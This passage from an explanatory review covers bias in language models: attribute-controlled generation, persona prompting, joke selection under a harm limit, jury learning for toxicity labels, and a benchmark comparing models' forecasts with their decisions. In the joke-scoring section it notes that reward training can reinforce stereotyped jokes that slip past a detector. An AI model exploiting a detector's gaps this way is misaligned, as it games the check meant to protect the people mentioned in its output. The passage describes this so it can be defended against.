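One method adds a special token to the vocabulary for each attribute, such as "male" and "female". One part of the loss is the KL divergence between the target distribution and the model's probabilities for these tokens. Another part rewards text that fits its token and penalises text that doesn't. To write a response, the system samples a token from the learned probabilities, then generates text to match it.

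The tests covered 39 British and American occupations, and the target was either the real proportion of men and women or an even split. The table gives the error in each gender's share, averaged over both countries and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Real-world target | Even target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 0.23 | 0.30 |
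| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Jiang and colleagues' method | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Stating the target in the prompt did not help. For an even split, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on balanced examples worked as well as the new method. Neither could have done much better, because chance alone produces an error of about 0.04 with 100 responses. The new method was clearly better only for the real-world proportions.

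*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. With an even gender target, it failed completely. Its error of 0.50 means that the models gave every worker in an occupation the same gender. Jiang and colleagues explain that such methods push a model towards a single best answer. This explanation fits the real-world targets, where most pairs favour one gender. But with an even target, half the pairs prefer a man and half a woman, so the preferences should cancel out. Perhaps training amplified small chance imbalances.

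The successes also came from a narrow task, in which the prompt asked for the attribute directly. When the models wrote stories about a day in a worker's life, the new method did no better than an ordinary prompt at producing an even gender split, with an average error of 0.34 for both. It did reduce the error for the stories' mood from 0.35 to 0.22. Jokes resemble stories more than one-word answers, so the gender results from the narrow task may not carry over to jokes.

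The choice of target remains a policy question. Women hold 21% of American software jobs, but one of the models, given an ordinary prompt, named a woman only 8% of the time. This exaggerates a real difference, so it counts here as a stereotyped output. Matching the 21% corrects the exaggeration, while an even split goes further and shows women holding a larger share of these jobs than they do now. Jiang and colleagues would use real proportions where accurate statistics matter, as in medical diagnosis, and warn that copying them elsewhere can reinforce inequality. With either target, a model can still write stories that demean the people in them.

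### Why a kinder persona is not a remedy

Developers who can't retrain a model may hope to reduce its bias with a prompt instead. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) tested whether giving a model a kinder or more honest personality makes it less biased. They prompted GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as someone high or low in one of six personality traits.

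The personas changed the tone of the models' writing about different social groups, often for all groups at once, but the gaps in tone between groups mostly stayed the same. Of 144 combinations of persona, model and type of group, a small minority showed a change larger than sampling noise, and about seven would do so by chance alone. For GPT-4o-mini, high agreeableness narrowed the gap between racial groups by 0.11 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, while personas defined by emotionality widened the gap between religious groups by 0.10.

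Few of these gaps changed reliably, which suggests that personas mostly leave them alone. Feng and colleagues conclude instead that personas redistribute bias without reducing it. On multiple-choice questions, the personas often increased bias. For example, a low-honesty persona raised Llama's score for stereotyped answers about poverty and physical appearance to the maximum. The experiment used only short personality descriptions and measured sentiment in open-ended text, so longer prompts or other measures might show more. Still, a friendlier tone is not evidence of fairer treatment, so a builder has to compare groups with each other before and after adding a persona.

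### Scoring jokes for humour and harm together

Dogra and colleagues argue that systems which pick the funniest joke need a second objective, because automatic scorers tended to rate stereotyped and toxic jokes higher. They did not test a system with both objectives, but their data suggest that it could work. Across the jokes rated by a language model, humour correlated only weakly with stereotyping (about 0.10) and toxicity (about 0.21), which leaves plenty of jokes that are both funny and harmless.

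If a system ranks jokes by humour minus a weight times harm, a high enough humour score can offset any amount of harm. A fixed limit on harm prevents this, because the system first discards every joke above the limit and then picks the funniest of the rest.

In the earlier example of selection without a limit, one joke in five was stereotyped, but the highest-scoring of twenty was stereotyped 33% of the time. If a detector first removes 90% of the stereotyped jokes, and wrongly removes 10% of the harmless ones, only 2.7% of the remaining jokes are stereotyped. The highest-scoring joke is then stereotyped about 5% of the time, nearly double the 2.7% rate, because the scorer still tends to rate stereotyped jokes higher.

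The calculation assumes that the detector misses funny and unfunny stereotypes equally often. Sly stereotyped jokes may be both funnier and harder to detect, in which case the winning joke will be stereotyped more often than calculated. Reward training makes this worse, because if a model is rewarded only for jokes that pass the detector, training also reinforces the stereotyped jokes that the detector misses. People, or at least a detector not used in training, therefore have to check the final jokes.

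### Predicting first and deciding afterwards

The limit on harm is an example of a more general design. One component predicts, as accurately as possible, how people will judge a text, including any prejudice in their judgments. A separate, human-readable rule determines what the system does with the prediction. The builder doesn't have to distort the prediction to get an acceptable decision, and people can change the rule without retraining the model.

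*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets a model's builder choose whose judgement counts. The model predicts how each rater in its training data would score the toxicity of a comment from 0 to 4, using the text, the rater's identity and the rater's demographic groups. The builder then sets the make-up of a twelve-person jury, for instance six women and six men, evenly split between four ethnic groups. The system draws matching raters at random, averages their predicted scores, repeats this with new draws and takes the median of the averages.

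The jury's makeup can depend on the comment. For example, six of the twelve seats might stay fixed while the other six go to women when the comment is about harassment of women. The system can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose a comment counts as toxic when the average rating exceeds 1, and the model predicts an average of 1.6 for women and 0.6 for men. A jury of four women and eight men averages 0.93, and one of five women and seven men averages 1.02. Replacing one man with a woman reverses the verdict, so a moderator may want to read that comment.

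For individual raters, Gordon and colleagues' model was off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. When the model used raters' groups but not their identities, the error was 0.81, so most of the gain came from including individual identities. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, close to the 0.60 for white raters.

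Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries, sixteen of which the researchers could analyse. These had 2.9 times as many nonwhite jurors as the original pool of raters, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The comparison was with the standard classifier, so some of that change may be due to the better model rather than the new juries. A fair test would use the same model to compare the new juries with a jury that had the original mix of raters. The 14% also doesn't show that the new decisions were better. Someone still has to choose the jurors, though jury learning makes that choice visible.

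*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) uses one model to identify which group a comment targets and another to predict how raters from that group would score its offensiveness. If their predicted judgement differs from the majority's, the system can send the comment to a human moderator.

The system's error in predicting the average rating by members of the targeted group was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the raters. It also predicted more accurately how much members of the group disagree with one another, which makes it less likely to treat the group as having a single opinion. The system is weakest at identifying which groups a comment targets. In a check of 100 comments, the model named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least some of them 81% of the time. A third of the groups it missed were targeted because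 of race.

The second model's inputs include each rater's demographics and answers to questions such as whether toxic posts are a problem. Race, that opinion and the social media a rater uses together predicted ratings as accurately as the full set of demographics, so a project could ask for far less personal information. But the researchers apparently split the data by comment, so most test raters had probably also appeared in training. Fewer than 9% of the distinct profiles belonged to more than one rater, so the model may partly have recognised individuals from their profiles, as happened in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiments, and the gains could be smaller for new raters.

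Fleisig and colleagues warn against substituting such predictions for the group itself. They recommend using the predictions to find comments where a community's members should give more labels or make the decision.

### When one language model does both jobs

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep forecasts separate from decisions when the same model is asked for both. Their 697 scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each describes two people with identical qualifications who differ in traits such as race, gender or class. The researchers prompted models separately for what is *likely* to happen to the two people and what *should* happen.

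The main score is the share of scenarios in which a model treats the two people equally when deciding, minus the share in which it predicts equal outcomes for them. A model that predicts discrimination but doesn't discriminate scores close to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52, while GPT-5.5 scored −0.14. Where the two people differed in race, Opus predicted unequal outcomes in 82% of scenarios and GPT-5.5 in 2%. GPT-5.5 seems to have given a judgement about fairness when asked for a prediction.

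Part of GPT-5.5's negative score comes from the test. In 255 scenarios, the deciding prompt told models to select one person, so they could treat the two equally only by refusing. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5 scored 0.02. When forced to choose, all six models favoured whoever was named first. Removing single cue words such as "should" or "likely" from a simplified prompt shifted average scores by up to 0.46.

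The benchmark doesn't check whether the forecasts are correct, so a high score shows only that a model's answers change with the question. Builders should therefore test a chatbot's forecasts against real ratings and keep the rule for acting on them outside the prompt. Otherwise, a model that treats every question as one about fairness would underestimate how many people will laugh at a prejudiced joke.

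### Choosing methods for three uses

A sarcasm classifier mostly needs to predict accurately how people will judge a reply. Its builder should start with soft labels, or with raters' past labels if each person has supplied enough, and rebalance the raters if they differ from the intended audience. The builder should then compare the errors for different groups of raters. If one group's errors are much larger, the builder should collect more of its labels and give the model information about raters before trying worst-group training, which in a text-only model can only reduce one group's errors by increasing another's. A swap penalty is justified only if people confirm that both versions of a reply mean the same thing. The builder should test contested and unanimous replies separately after each change, because soft labels can improve predictions for contested texts while worsening them for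 unanimous ones, as Bazaid and Zubiaga found. The classifier should report the predicted share of people who hear sarcasm rather than a yes-or-no label.

A content-moderation aid needs a forecast of how people will judge a post and a rule for deciding whether to remove it. The builder should keep all sincere labels and predict individual raters' judgements where possible. Before looking at the results, the moderation team should write down whose predicted judgements count and how many of those people must favour removal. The right threshold depends on the platform, as Pandya and colleagues argue. A person should review the post if the targeted group and the majority disagree, if a small change in the chosen raters would reverse the outcome, or if the system can't tell whom the post is about. The team should also check how often the system wrongly flags harmless posts that mention a group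 or use its dialect. If this happens often, the team should first ask speakers of the dialect or members of the group to relabel a sample, and consider a training penalty only for gaps in error rates that remain.

For a *joke writer*, the builder should limit harm before trying to make the jokes funnier. The builder should have people from the groups that the jokes mention rate a sample, and use their ratings to choose a detector and set the limit. The system then generates several jokes, discards those above the limit and picks the funniest of the rest. The builder can also instruct the system to be kind or inoffensive, but this doesn't replace the filter. If the builder later trains the model on these choices, people should rate the new jokes before release, and the builder should check that the model hasn't stopped joking about some groups.
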